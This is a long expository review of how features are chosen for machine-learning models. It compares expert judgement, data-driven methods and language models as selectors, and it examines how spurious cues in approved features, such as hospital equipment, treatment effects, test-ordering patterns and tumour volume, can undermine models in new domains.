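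Features tied to a particular AI model or topic became rarer or disappeared in the test data. The rate of a "Final Answer" heading, typical of the model DeepSeek-R1, fell from 93.6% in the training data to 0% in the test data. The rate of mathematical notation that boxes the answer fell from 99% to 29%. General measures of vocabulary, such as the share of words that occur only once, can be calculated for every text. Condrey argues that these measures reflect how a text was produced rather than what it is about, and should therefore carry over to other subjects.

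Condrey's proposed rule is to distrust any feature whose definition mentions a specific AI model, output format or topic, which can be done without test data. This is a clear example of concept-based selection, and it would have flagged the "Final Answer" heading. But Condrey developed these categories after seeing which features had failed on this task, so the same task cannot be used to test them.

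The features that passed did not improve the results much either. Condrey's first classifier had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.97 on validation data and 0.69 on test data. A revised version that dropped five of the tied features and added seven vocabulary measures scored 0.89 and 0.69. The vocabulary measures alone raised the validation score by 0.172 but the test score by only 0.009. A feature can have a value in every text and still lose its relation to the label. For instance, people and AI models may differ in how often they repeat words when they solve equations, but not in the same way when they write about business.

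A feature that never appears in the new domain can also do harm, although Condrey describes it as making no contribution. If the heading was common in AI-written training solutions and rare in human ones, a model may treat its absence as evidence of a human author, which would bias it towards labelling every business text as human.

In a second task, which covered essays, news and fiction, Condrey applied the rule before building the system and chose 44 features that make sense in any genre. The system came seventh, with a score of 0.891 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Condrey did not compare it with a version built without the rule. The system also included a neural network that read the raw text and a classifier that used short sequences of characters and words, so the 44 features were only part of its input.

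The first task had nine teams, and the winning system barely relied on selected features. It used two large language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify each solution, and used the feature-based classifier only when they disagreed. It scored 0.85 on the test data.

### Causal guidance without human judgement

Methods presented as causal do not always use prior knowledge. The feature-engineering method in *CAFE* gets its causal structure from the training data. An algorithm looks for a sparse network of linear relations with no loops, then sorts the features into direct causes of the target, indirect causes and everything else. Three software agents use these groups to build new features. One chooses a group, another chooses an operation such as division, and the third chooses a second group when the operation needs one.

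The agents learn from a reward that favours likely causes. Apart from terms for variety and complexity, it is

$$R = \Delta\,(1 + \alpha\Psi),$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in validation score, $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $\Psi$ is larger when the new features draw on likely causes. An improvement therefore earns more if it comes from a cause, but a feature built from non-causes can still succeed if it raises the score enough. The paper also claims that the bonus softens the penalty when a causal feature lowers the score. The formula does the opposite, because a negative $\Delta$ becomes more negative.

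When the domain changed, the method lost up to four times less performance than a similar method without causal guidance. This is encouraging evidence for treating causal structure as a preference, but it doesn't show that people can identify good features, since nobody judged whether a feature was relevant. The guidance may also have helped by narrowing the search, as the four groups may have done for the cadets' linear models.

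Inferring the structure from data also leaves some of the problems that prior knowledge is supposed to solve. The algorithm assumes no hidden confounders, and it cannot detect a shortcut that always accompanies the target in the training data. Nastl and Hardt's attempts to infer causes from data mostly failed. *CAFE* puts effects of the target in the same low-priority group as unrelated features, so it would favour a reliable symptom no more than an irrelevant column.

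### Results by type of knowledge

The studies use different measures and baselines, so counting how many favour each method would be misleading. The table lists what each study compared.

| Study | Link between features and target | Baseline | Change between training and test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sao Pedro and colleagues, inquiry skills | Theory of what the skill involves, plus tuning on labels | Filter for redundancy that ignored the labels | Skills more common; same pupils and simulation | Kappa 0.45 against 0.30, and 0.70 against 0.24 |
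| Tanaka and colleagues, order-only algorithms | Exact rules of the algorithms | Ordinary features | Stretched values | $R^2$ 0.66 against 0.23 |
| Pamornchainavakul and colleagues, pig virus | Parts of proteins that antibodies can reach | Whole proteins, with or without Boruta | Other laboratories and strains | Restricted features generally better; best internal result also used Boruta |
| Gambiraža and colleagues, cadets | One feature from each of four research-based groups | Any four of the 20 most correlated features | None | Error 0.72 against 1.10 with a shared set; no gain on average with separate sets |
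| Condrey, AI-written solutions | How a text was produced | Same classifier without vocabulary measures | Mathematics to mainly business | Test F1 higher by 0.009 |
| *CAFE*, feature engineering | Causes inferred from data | Similar method without causal guidance | Simulated and natural changes | Loss up to four times smaller |

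## How reliable judgements of relevance are

Concept-based selection works only if the people who approve features can tell good ones from bad ones. The break-even model gives a rough idea of how well they must do this. Suppose that a share $q$ of the candidate features will reverse their relation to the target in a new domain and the rest will not change. The features are independent and equally strong. A judge rejects a share $h$ of the features that will reverse and a share $f$ of those that will not. Rejecting a feature that reverses saves three times as much squared error as rejecting a stable one costs, so the judge's choices beat the full set only if

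$$3qh > (1-q)f, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{h}{f} > \frac{1-q}{3q}.$$

If one feature in ten will reverse, the judge must be more than three times as likely to reject a bad feature as a good one to do better than no judge. If only one in 50 will reverse, the ratio must exceed 16. A cautious judge who rejects every doubtful feature can easily make the results worse.

Studies rarely report these two rates, so the evidence about them is indirect. Many features Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal were among those whose relations changed most, which is a discouraging sign.

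### Empirical and rational keying

Psychologists faced the same choice decades earlier when deciding which questions to include in personality tests. In empirical keying, which corresponds to data-driven selection, test developers keep a question if people in two groups answer it differently, whatever its content. The best-known example is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire from the 1940s. Its developers compared the answers of psychiatric patients with those of people outside psychiatric care and kept the statements that the two groups answered differently. In rational keying, which corresponds to concept-based selection, test developers keep a question because its content fits the trait.

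Empirical keying can admit "subtle" items, which have no obvious link to the construct. For example, if depressed patients preferred baths to showers, a question about bathing would count towards a depression score. Such items are attractive because people find it hard to fake an answer when they can't tell what the question measures. But items selected because of a chance difference between the groups look just the same.

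The damage from chance can be large. Imagine 500 questions that have nothing to do with depression, answered by 50 patients and 50 other people. At the usual 5% threshold, about 25 questions will separate the groups by chance, with an average correlation of about 0.235 with group membership. Now add up the 25 answers, scoring each in the direction that the sample suggests. The correlation between this total and group membership, in the same sample, is roughly

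$$\frac{25 \times 0.235}{\sqrt{25 + 25 \times 24 \times 0.235^2}} \approx 0.77.$$

When questions are selected by how well they predict an outcome in one sample, part of their apparent accuracy is due to chance. That part has an expected value of zero in a new sample, and psychologists call the resulting loss shrinkage. Rational keying, which selects questions by judgement, is much less prone to shrinkage because the sample isn't used to decide which questions stay, but it can miss good questions that nobody would have thought of.

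Some real questions are useful, so which method does better has to be tested. Burisch (1978), in *Construction strategies for multiscale personality inventories*, built scales from a single pool of questions in three ways. His "external" strategy was empirical keying, his "deductive" strategy was rational keying, and his "inductive" strategy grouped questions whose answers were correlated. He gave the scales to 138 students and compared their scores with peer ratings on 21 traits.

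The choice of strategy made very little difference to how well the scales agreed with the ratings, which replicated the main finding of Goldberg's 1972 study. But the deductive scales were considerably shorter and took much less effort to build.

A tie is a good result for human judgement, since the deductive strategy, unlike the external one, needs no data on the target. But relevance is easy to judge in personality questions. Anyone can see what "Do you enjoy parties?" has to do with sociability, whereas judging the link between a laboratory value and an illness may take years of training. The ratings also came from one population of students, so the study provides evidence about accuracy under stable conditions but little about accuracy after a change of domain.

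### Experts and algorithms today

In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, Kornowicz and Thommes measured what users want and what they do, so the paper does not settle which method of selecting features makes better models. Their final sample was 216 people in the United Kingdom, who made predictions about heart disease and football matches with advice from a model. About half could choose whether an expert, an algorithm or both together had selected the model's features. The others were randomly assigned a method.

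People with a choice preferred the combination, then the expert, then the algorithm. But those assigned a method followed the advice equally often whichever method they got, and having a choice made no difference to how often people followed it. The researchers say explicitly that they were not concerned with whether this reliance was appropriate. The experiment therefore shows that users like inputs to be chosen by experts, which may give developers a reason to advertise it, but it does not show that the experts chose well.

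They cite an earlier study in which features drawn from a literature review significantly improved the accuracy of a heart disease classifier. They also warn that the variety of datasets and possible combinations makes it hard to say which approach is better.

Inconsistent practice also makes judgements of relevance hard to evaluate. Rao, Liu and Sengupta (2026), in *Theory-Driven Feature Engineering For Machine Learning Method*, reviewed studies that use theory to design features. The studies drew on many theories and methods but lacked a structured and consistent approach, including when selecting features. Two teams can therefore both call their features theory-driven even if one required a known mechanism linking each feature to the outcome and the other required only that they concern the same subject. Until studies state which rule they applied, their results can't easily be combined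 to estimate how reliable such judgements are.

### Language models as selectors

Large language models are trained on far more text about most subjects than any panel could read, and querying them costs little. Li, Tan and Liu (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection*, distinguish two ways of using them. In data-driven selection, the model receives values from the dataset and looks for statistical relations. In text-based selection, it receives only descriptions and relies on what it learned in training, so it takes the place of the expert.

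The best-known test of the text-based approach is *LLM-Select* (Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar, 2024). In the simplest version, the researchers gave a language model the names of one feature and the target, but none of the data, and asked for an importance score between 0 and 1. They then trained an ordinary model on the features with the highest scores.

They tried this on 14 small datasets, with roughly 10 to 70 features each, and compared it with ten data-driven methods and random selection. GPT-4's scores were competitive with the best of these methods, including LASSO. Four of the datasets were released after the language models' training data ended, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them. Of these four, GPT-4 beat the best data-driven method on a dataset about YouTube and matched it on one about basketball. The smallest model, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, did well on the YouTube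 dataset but was close to random selection on the basketball one.

The results also held on seven larger datasets with about 3,000 features each. GPT-4's choices did best overall on four tasks from American census data and matched the best data-driven method on three tasks about diagnoses in intensive care.

This is impressive evidence that a language model knows which features usually predict an outcome, but weaker evidence that it can recognise a shortcut. The training and test cases came from the same datasets, and the model was asked about importance for prediction, which a shortcut may well have. Larger language models also gave scores that agreed more closely with importance measures calculated from the data. This agreement is useful when the scores are a substitute for data, but scores that always agreed with the data would give no protection against its flaws.

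More recent results on accuracy are less favourable. Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, tested two open models on six datasets. The models saw feature names and summary statistics, such as averages and ranges, but no individual cases. The table gives averages over three classification tasks and three regression tasks. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance level.

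| Selector | Features kept | AUC | $R^2$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (all features) | 100% | 0.909 | 0.701 |
| XGBoost importance | 49% | 0.897 | 0.689 |
| XGBoost importance, smaller set | 33% | 0.890 | 0.646 |
| Llama-3.3, 70 billion parameters | 61% | 0.878 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 30% | 0.819 | 0.571 |

XGBoost importance is a data-driven method that ranks features by how much they help a set of decision trees. It did much better than the small language model, even when it kept only a third of the features and used only the training cases. Fine-tuning the small model to choose predictive features did not consistently help. The larger model came close to the data-driven methods on regression. Model size probably explains much of the disagreement with Jeong and colleagues, whose small models were also unreliable. Both models in the newer study are well behind the strongest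 ones available in 2026. These tests did not use shifted data either.

To test what the small model relied on, the researchers gave it the features under their real names, under meaningless names, or with the real names shuffled so that every name belonged to the wrong column. It had to choose the same number of features each time. On regression, $R^2$ averaged 0.556 with real names, 0.359 with meaningless names and about 0.395 with shuffled ones, so correct names helped the model choose better features.

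But the model also relied on column names when they were wrong. When predicting house prices, it scored 0.886 with real names, about 0.854 with meaningless ones and only 0.542 with shuffled ones. Each column kept its own summary statistics, so a careful reader could have noticed that some of the shuffled names did not fit. The model often picked the same names as before, and therefore entirely different columns. Names in real datasets aren't shuffled, but some are misleading. For example, a column called "severity" may record which ward a patient was in.

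### Language-model knowledge under a change of domain

The clearest evidence about shifted data comes from a softer use of prior knowledge. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, asked language models how strongly each feature should affect the target and in which direction. They then fitted a linear or logistic regression that balances these guesses against the data. In its basic form, the method chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

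$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j (\beta_j - \mu_j)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the coefficients fit the training data and $\mu_j$ is the average guess for feature $j$. Ridge regression, the baseline, sets every $\mu_j$ to zero. The researchers chose $\lambda$, the weight of the guesses, by testing on held-out cases from the training domain. Other versions of the method also give more weight to guesses on which the language model's repeated answers agreed.

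The researchers used 12 variants of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and collected 50 answers from each for every dataset. In the prompts, they described the training population but did not reveal where they would test. The table shows the gain over the baseline for a representative version of the method on each dataset. Gains are reductions in squared error for house prices and cancer deaths, and increases in AUC for the other datasets.

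| Target | Training domain | Test domain | Training cases | Gain in-domain | Gain out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| House prices | Newer housing | Older housing | 284 | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| Cancer deaths | Counties in the US South | Other US counties | 1,106 | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| Heart disease | Cleveland | Hungary and Switzerland | 242 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Diabetes | Aged 29 or under | Over 29 | 316 | 3.7% | 1.0% |
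| Income | Private sector | Other sectors | 27,124 | None | None |

The language models' guesses helped on four of the five datasets. On three of these, they helped at least as much in-domain as in the new domain, so their main benefit was to make up for a shortage of training cases. The gain was specific to the new domain only for cancer deaths, where it averaged 2.4% over repeated splits of the training data (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 3.0%). A single dataset gives only limited support to the claim that language models can identify which relations will hold in a new domain.

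To test whether the knowledge was really about these features, the researchers attached the guesses to the wrong features or flipped their signs at random, then fitted the models again. The real guesses did significantly better in 20 of 24 comparisons. However, the prompts included the researchers' hints about the expected direction of the main effects, such as that blood glucose is the strongest predictor of diabetes, so part of the successful judgement was human. Most of the datasets are also old and widely copied, so the language models may have been trained on them.

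Choosing a good judge of relevance was as hard as choosing good features. There were 48 combinations of language model and fitting method for each dataset. For house prices, their effect on out-of-domain performance ranged from a 2.3% loss to an 11.2% gain. The combination that did best on held-out cases from the training domain gained only 2.7% out of domain. On every dataset, the worst combination did worse than using no prior knowledge.

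A judge's confidence was also an unreliable guide. Giving more weight to consistent answers greatly improved predictions of house prices, but made predictions of cancer deaths worse than weighting all guesses equally did. Agreement between judges is only slightly better evidence. All 12 variants gave the same sign to the most important feature on each of the four datasets where the guesses helped, but they were given the same hints and trained on overlapping text. Answers were occasionally absurd. In one of 50 attempts, one variant estimated that raising the property-tax rate by one unit would lower a home's value by $50,000.

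*What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also tests on shifted data. Its training samples leave out part of the population (one contains only patients with normal blood sugar), and its tests use the whole population. The method takes its guesses from the probabilities that a language model assigns to words with opposite meanings. Langseth and colleagues report that it beat one earlier way of extracting knowledge from language models on 13 of 15 datasets and another on 11.

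*INCONVENIENT* (2026) is a benchmark whose training samples weaken, strengthen or reverse the relations between features and target, while its test cases come from the original population. This setup is close to the break-even model, and it should directly test whether prior knowledge can correct a relation that is distorted in the training data.

In these projects, prior knowledge influences how much weight a feature gets. Selection is cruder because a feature is either in or out, and the data can't correct a wrong rejection. The projects' results are therefore encouraging for using prior knowledge in general, but they don't show whether a language model can approve features for a new domain.

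### Explanations found after the fact

When a judgement is made matters as much as who makes it. One example is the question about flu vaccination in a survey used to predict diabetes. If people with diabetes turn out to be vaccinated more often, the reason could be that doctors urge them to get the vaccine because flu is more dangerous for them. If they turn out to be vaccinated less often, the reason could be that people who look after their health both get vaccinated and avoid diabetes. Someone who has seen the result will find an explanation that fits it, so having one is little evidence that the feature is relevant.

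An example with invented numbers shows how much information this destroys. Suppose 30% of the candidate features are truly relevant. A judge who has not seen the results approves 80% of the relevant features and 20% of the irrelevant ones. Of the approved features,

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 63\%$$

are relevant. Now suppose the same judge first learns that all of these features predict the target, and finds a plausible story for 95% of the relevant ones and 90% of the irrelevant ones. Only 31% of the approved features are then relevant, barely more than if the judge had approved everything. The judge knows just as much about the subject as before but has lost the ability to say no.

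Many studies that combine theory with data run this risk. For instance, the expert in the student-inquiry study ranked only features that already correlated with the labels. The expert may still have judged them fairly, but the order of the steps makes it impossible to tell.

Hyde's slides, *Theory Driven Machine Learning*, distinguish applying theory before training from explaining the model afterwards, using the example of a model that detects deception in the language of chief executives. Before training, theory guides the choice of features. Afterwards, tools such as SHAP values estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. These tools can reveal that a model relies on something absurd, but they are much less useful for confirming that a feature is sensible, because the person reading the results already knows that the feature helped the model.

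Hyde's slides also list checks that do not depend on anyone's sense of what is plausible, such as whether the deception scores predict later lawsuits and fraud. A model can fail such a check even when everyone involved finds the model convincing.

### Blind approval and written criteria

The obvious remedy is to ask for approval from someone who has not seen the results. Baker's *Assignment 9* asks students to do this as an exercise. They first build the best model they can from any of their features. Then they explain the problem to a friend, ideally an expert in the subject, and share the list of features without saying how well any of them worked. The friend picks the features that seem likely to be genuinely useful, and must leave out at least one. The students then build the best model they can from the friend's choices and compare the two models.

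The exercise teaches the right habit, but its comparison can't show the main benefit. Both models are cross-validated on data from the same source, where a shortcut still works. The first model could also have used any combination of features that the friend's list allows, so if the students searched thoroughly, the second model could at best match its score. The approval step will probably lower the score in this comparison, and any gain would appear only in data from another setting. The blinding is also incomplete, because the students built some of the features after seeing what worked.

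No published experiment seems to compare inputs approved with and without sight of the model's results and then test both in a new domain. The closest evidence comes from Jeong and colleagues, who had GPT-4 choose features in three ways. In one, it chose them one at a time and saw after each choice how well a model with the features so far performed. In the other two, it saw no results. All three did about equally well on nearly every dataset, so withholding the results made little difference to in-domain performance. It is unknown whether withholding them also kept out shortcuts, because the experiments included no change in the data that would expose them.

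Blinding is harder to guarantee for a language model than for a person, because the model may have been trained on the dataset or on papers that analyse it, and nobody can remove what it learned from them. Jeong and colleagues partly addressed this by testing language models on datasets published after the models' training ended and on hospital records with restricted access.

Another weakness is that "relevant" can mean almost anything. A useful written criterion addresses this by making the judge commit to claims that could turn out to be false: what connects the feature with the construct, whether the relation should be positive or negative, and why it should still hold where people will use the model. For flu vaccination, a judge would have to write down "more common among people with diabetes" before seeing the data, and could not switch to the opposite claim later. In the experiments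 with flipped signs, the real signs gave significantly better predictions than random ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, which is some evidence that the direction is worth recording.

A clear criterion can also select the wrong features. Nastl and Hardt's written definition of a causal feature produced a list that other researchers could check and dispute, but it did not test whether those features were stable across domains. A panel that wants a model to work in new domains has to judge stability separately.

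Anyone who uses a panel can test its judgement with the method Langseth and colleagues applied to language models. If the panel approved 20 of 60 features, they can train the same kind of model on the panel's set and on many random sets of 20, then compare the models in a domain that played no part in the selection. If the panel's set does no better than most of the random ones, the panel has reduced the number of features without contributing useful knowledge.

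## Spurious cues that pass through approved features

A panel approves a feature by its name, but the recorded values can contain spurious cues. White blood cell count is obviously relevant to an infection, yet the numbers in that column also depend on the laboratory's equipment, on why a doctor ordered the test, and on what the hospital enters when nobody ordered it. A model can use all of this, so approving the feature does not control what the model learns from it.

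### A blood test that identifies the hospital

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Hospitals A and B have 100 patients each. At A, 40 patients have a certain disease, and at B, 10 do. Both hospitals measure the same protein in every patient's blood. Specialists approve the test because they have good reason to connect the protein with the disease, but the protein has no relation to the disease at either hospital. A's equipment always gives higher readings than B's.

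A researcher pools the data and ranks all 200 patients by their readings. The AUC depends on 50 × 150 = 7,500 pairs, each with one ill and one healthy patient.

| Ill patient at | Healthy patient at | Pairs | Ill patient has the higher reading |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | A | 2,400 | 50% |
| A | B | 3,600 | 100% |
| B | A | 600 | 0% |
| B | B | 900 | 50% |

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1{,}200 + 3{,}600 + 0 + 450}{7{,}500} = 0.70$$

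Within each hospital, the AUC is 0.50, which is chance level. Deleting the hospital's name from the data makes no difference, because any reading reveals the hospital. A random held-out sample would also give an AUC of about 0.70.

A model fitted to these data assigns a 40% risk to patients with high readings and a 10% risk to those with low readings. Suppose a third hospital has the same equipment as A but a disease rate of 10%. The model would assign every patient there a 40% risk, four times the true average. The difference in equipment causes this error only because the disease rates at A and B also differ. If the disease had been equally common at both, the pooled AUC would have been 0.50.

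### Asthma and deaths from pneumonia

A feature can be relevant and correctly measured but still mislead, because doctors give different treatment to patients who have it. In the mid-1990s, a US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Any panel would approve a history of asthma as a feature. But a program that learned simple rules found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients.

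The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek medical help sooner. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that lowered their death rate.

If $t$ is the treatment a patient receives and $x$ the patient's features, the risk in the data is an average over treatments:

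$$P(\text{death} \mid x) = \sum_t P(\text{death} \mid x, t)\,P(t \mid x).$$

In an invented example, 25% of patients with asthma die under ordinary care and 8% die in intensive care. If 90% of them go to intensive care, their overall death rate is $0.9 \times 8\% + 0.1 \times 25\% = 9.7\%$. If 11% of other patients die, asthma looks protective. The model's predictions are accurate as long as treatment stays the same, but the hospital wants to know what would happen under ordinary care. The label is therefore part of the problem, because it records whether patients died after the treatment they received, which is a poor measure of their risk under ordinary care.

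The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers decided not to use the networks on patients because, although they could have dealt with the asthma pattern, they had no way to find out what similar patterns the networks had learned. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could fix that by changing the weight for asthma.

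Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). It covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. Their model adds up a separate curve for each of 46 features, plus terms for a few pairs of features, so a person can inspect every part. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843). Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, effects nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

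They propose either setting the contribution of asthma to zero or having an expert redraw it as positive. Setting it to zero still underestimates the danger, because it treats asthma as harmless. Redrawing it requires an estimate of how many patients with asthma would die under ordinary care, and the data contain few patients with asthma who received only ordinary care. Unlike setting the contribution to zero, deleting the asthma column and retraining the model could let other columns, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, take over part of the pattern.

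Accuracy on held-out patients cannot reveal the problem, because they received the same kind of care. Data from another hospital would not help either if that hospital also sends people with asthma to intensive care. The problem was found because the model was readable and a person knew which direction to expect. Checking the direction works only when treatment reverses a relation. In the invented example, suppose 12% of patients with asthma died in intensive care instead of 8%. Their overall death rate would be 13.3%, so asthma would correctly raise the predicted risk, but by far too little. A reader who looked only at the direction would approve it.

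Treatment can also change over time. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, list revised treatment protocols as one reason the same patient features can come to predict a different outcome. Even a forecast of what will happen under current care then goes out of date.

### Tests that doctors order on suspicion

Medical records contain a white blood cell count only if somebody ordered the test. The column therefore reflects both the patient's blood and the doctor's decision to test it. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, separated the two using records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. They measured how well each of 272 laboratory tests predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later.

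For white blood cell counts, the circumstances of the test often mattered more than the result. Each row of the table compares three-year survival rates for patients who had a normal result in worrying circumstances and patients who had an abnormal result in more ordinary ones.

| Normal result | Abnormal result | Normal | Abnormally low | Abnormally high |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Test at 4 am | Test at 4 pm | 85.4% | 93.0% | 91.4% |
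| Test on a Sunday | Test on a Wednesday | 87.8% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last test | At least a year after the last test | 78.9% | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Doctors seldom order a blood test in the middle of the night, or repeat one within a day, unless they think the patient is seriously ill. The hour of the test does not itself affect the patient's health.

After adjusting for age, sex and race, Agniel and colleagues found that the mere existence of an order was significantly related to survival for 233 of the 272 tests. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these, and more likely to survive for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others typical of routine check-ups. They also compared how well the timing and the results of two successive tests predicted survival. Timing or results improved on a prediction from age, sex and race for 174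 kinds of test, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them.

The researchers deliberately kept these models simple, with only one kind of test in each. Timing might add much less to a full model that includes diagnoses and medicines. Some substances in the blood also vary naturally over the day, so the hour of a test partly reflects a little biology. For most tests that patients had twice, the best model used both timing and results.

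Whether this information is spurious depends on how people will use the model. A test order reflects a doctor's experience and examination of the patient, which may not appear elsewhere in the record. An insurer that forecasts costs may have no reason to ignore test orders. But if a hospital starts testing everyone on admission, an order no longer indicates suspicion. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model built on such patterns might be useful only at the hospitals that supplied the data. If a model is meant to alert doctors to sick patients, their own test orders will mostly trigger alerts about problems they already suspect.

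The way a dataset records missing values can hide a spurious cue in an approved feature. In the pneumonia data, a 0 for a blood test of kidney function usually meant that the test wasn't done or that staff assumed the result was normal, and the model learned that a 0 lowers the risk. For heart rate, 91% of patients had a 0, and nobody had a recorded value between 40 and 120. The "heart rate" column mainly recorded whether the rate was abnormal enough to write down. Filling the gaps with the average does not remove this information, because few measured values exactly equal the average and a decision tree can single out the entries that do.

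Researchers sometimes try to avoid gaps by including only patients with enough data, but this favours sicker patients. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in class 4 of the scale anaesthetists use to grade illness had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as patients in class 1, the healthiest.

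A direct check is to train a model that sees only which tests a patient had and when, with all results removed. If it does nearly as well as the full model, the results add little. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* includes control analyses of this kind. Its data cover 39 substances that doctors rarely measure all at once, and it acknowledges that the pattern of missing measurements may be informative. The check can show that this pattern predicts the outcome, but a model given both the pattern and the results may rely on either.

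### A tumour signature that measured volume

A feature's name can also describe something that the feature hardly measures. In radiomics, researchers calculate hundreds of numerical features from medical scans, such as the brightness, shape and texture of a tumour. Putz and Fietkau (2021), in *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics*, recount how the field's best-known result was developed, a 2014 "signature" that predicted how long cancer patients would live. Its developers started with 440 features and chose one each for brightness, shape and texture, plus a filtered version of the texture feature. After they fitted the signature to 422 lung cancer patients, it predicted survival at three other centres, and later studies confirmed it on three more sets of patients.

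Welch, McIntosh and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development*, tested whether the signature depended on texture. They randomly rearranged the voxels, the small cubes that make up a three-dimensional scan, but kept the outline of each tumour. This destroys texture and leaves volume unchanged. A signature fitted to the original scans reached a concordance of 0.64 (0.5 is chance level) on patients with head and neck cancer. It reached the same concordance with the scrambled scans, as did tumour volume alone.

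The definitions of the features explain this. The brightness feature, called energy, adds up the squared intensity $I_i$ of every voxel in the tumour:

$$\text{energy} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i^2 = N \times (\text{average of } I^2).$$

The number of voxels, $N$, is proportional to the tumour's volume, so a tumour twice as large as another of identical tissue has twice the energy. The texture feature, grey-level non-uniformity, had a correlation of 0.97 or higher with volume. The developers had preferred features that stayed the same when a patient had a second scan or when another doctor drew the tumour's outline. Welch and colleagues suspect that this preference favoured features that depend on volume.

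Tests at new hospitals did not expose the problem, because large tumours are dangerous everywhere. For predicting survival, the signature only made a simple measurement complicated, but the problem undermined the claim that it captured something about tumour biology that doctors could not easily see. Putz and Fietkau think Welch and colleagues go slightly too far in calling it a mere surrogate for volume. The original study had found that adding the signature to volume improved concordance at all three external centres, though only by 0.01 to 0.03. The shape feature also had little correlation with volume and predicted survival independently. The two studies used different software, so their feature values will not have been identical.

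Other work suggests that the problem is common. *Repeatability and prognostic value of radiomic features* studied two other cancers and found that features that depend on volume predicted outcomes significantly better than those that do not. *Uncontrolled Confounders May Lead to False or Overvalued Radiomics Signature* argues that a signature must add information beyond known predictors, above all tumour size. Features can also reflect the equipment used. A review, *Radiomics in Medical Imaging* (2026), still lists differences in how hospitals acquire and process scans as a major reason results are hard to reproduce. Similarly, a measure of voice quality meant to detect depression may also respond to the microphone or the room.

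This case suggests two checks. One is to compare the feature with a simple measurement it might be tracking, which works only if somebody thinks of the right measurement. The other is to destroy the property the feature is supposed to measure and see whether predictions get worse. This is the reverse of the Rubber Ruler Test, which changes something irrelevant and checks that predictions stay the same. If scrambling leaves accuracy unchanged, the model does not need texture. If accuracy falls, the model may still be using a shortcut, because scrambling also destroys any noise pattern typical of one scanner.

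A feature may also measure the right thing imprecisely. In *The Effect of Feature Reliability on the Generalization of Machine Learning Models*, Zhang (2024) compared more and less reliable measures of 607 programming students and 1,730 pupils in Shanghai. Models that used the less reliable measures usually lost more accuracy between training and test data, and the difference was larger for complex models. The more and less reliable sets of measures contained different features, so something other than reliability may have contributed. The test cases came from the same source as the training cases, so the results are evidence about overfitting to noise rather than about performance in new domains.

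### Words and measurements that change meaning

The same feature value can mean different things in different groups. In 2020, Jaidka and colleagues estimated the well-being of US counties from the words people used on Twitter. Simple counts of positive and negative words gave inconsistent estimates because people in different places use such words differently.

This can reverse a relation, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in every region, each extra point of well-being raises the share of positive words in a person's posts by half a percentage point. In one region, average well-being is 7 and positive words make up 3% of posts. In another, where people habitually write "love" and "great" more often, average well-being is 6 and the share is 4%. A model trained on these regional averages learns that positive words indicate lower well-being, although within each region they indicate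 higher well-being.

Researchers often look for this problem by fitting the relation separately in each group. In this case, separate fits would show that the regional averages are misleading, but not that the two regions use words differently, because the relation is the same in both. To detect that difference, researchers need a measure of well-being that does not depend on words, such as a survey.

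Medical features have the same weakness. Butler and colleagues note that scores on the Glasgow coma scale, which rates a patient's consciousness, can depend on who does the rating. A model may learn from weights and heights measured by nurses and then receive less accurate figures reported by patients. Definitions also change. COVID-19 had no specific diagnosis code in the standard classification until April 2020, so hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

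Better diagnosis can change the meaning of cancer stages without changing anyone's health. Suppose three patients with early-stage cancer live for 10, 9 and 5 years, and two with late-stage cancer live for 3 years and 1 year. The averages are 8 and 2 years. A more sensitive scan then shows that the patient who lives for 5 years has late-stage cancer. The averages rise to 9.5 and 3 years, although nobody lives longer, and a model trained on data from before the new scan will underestimate survival in both stages.

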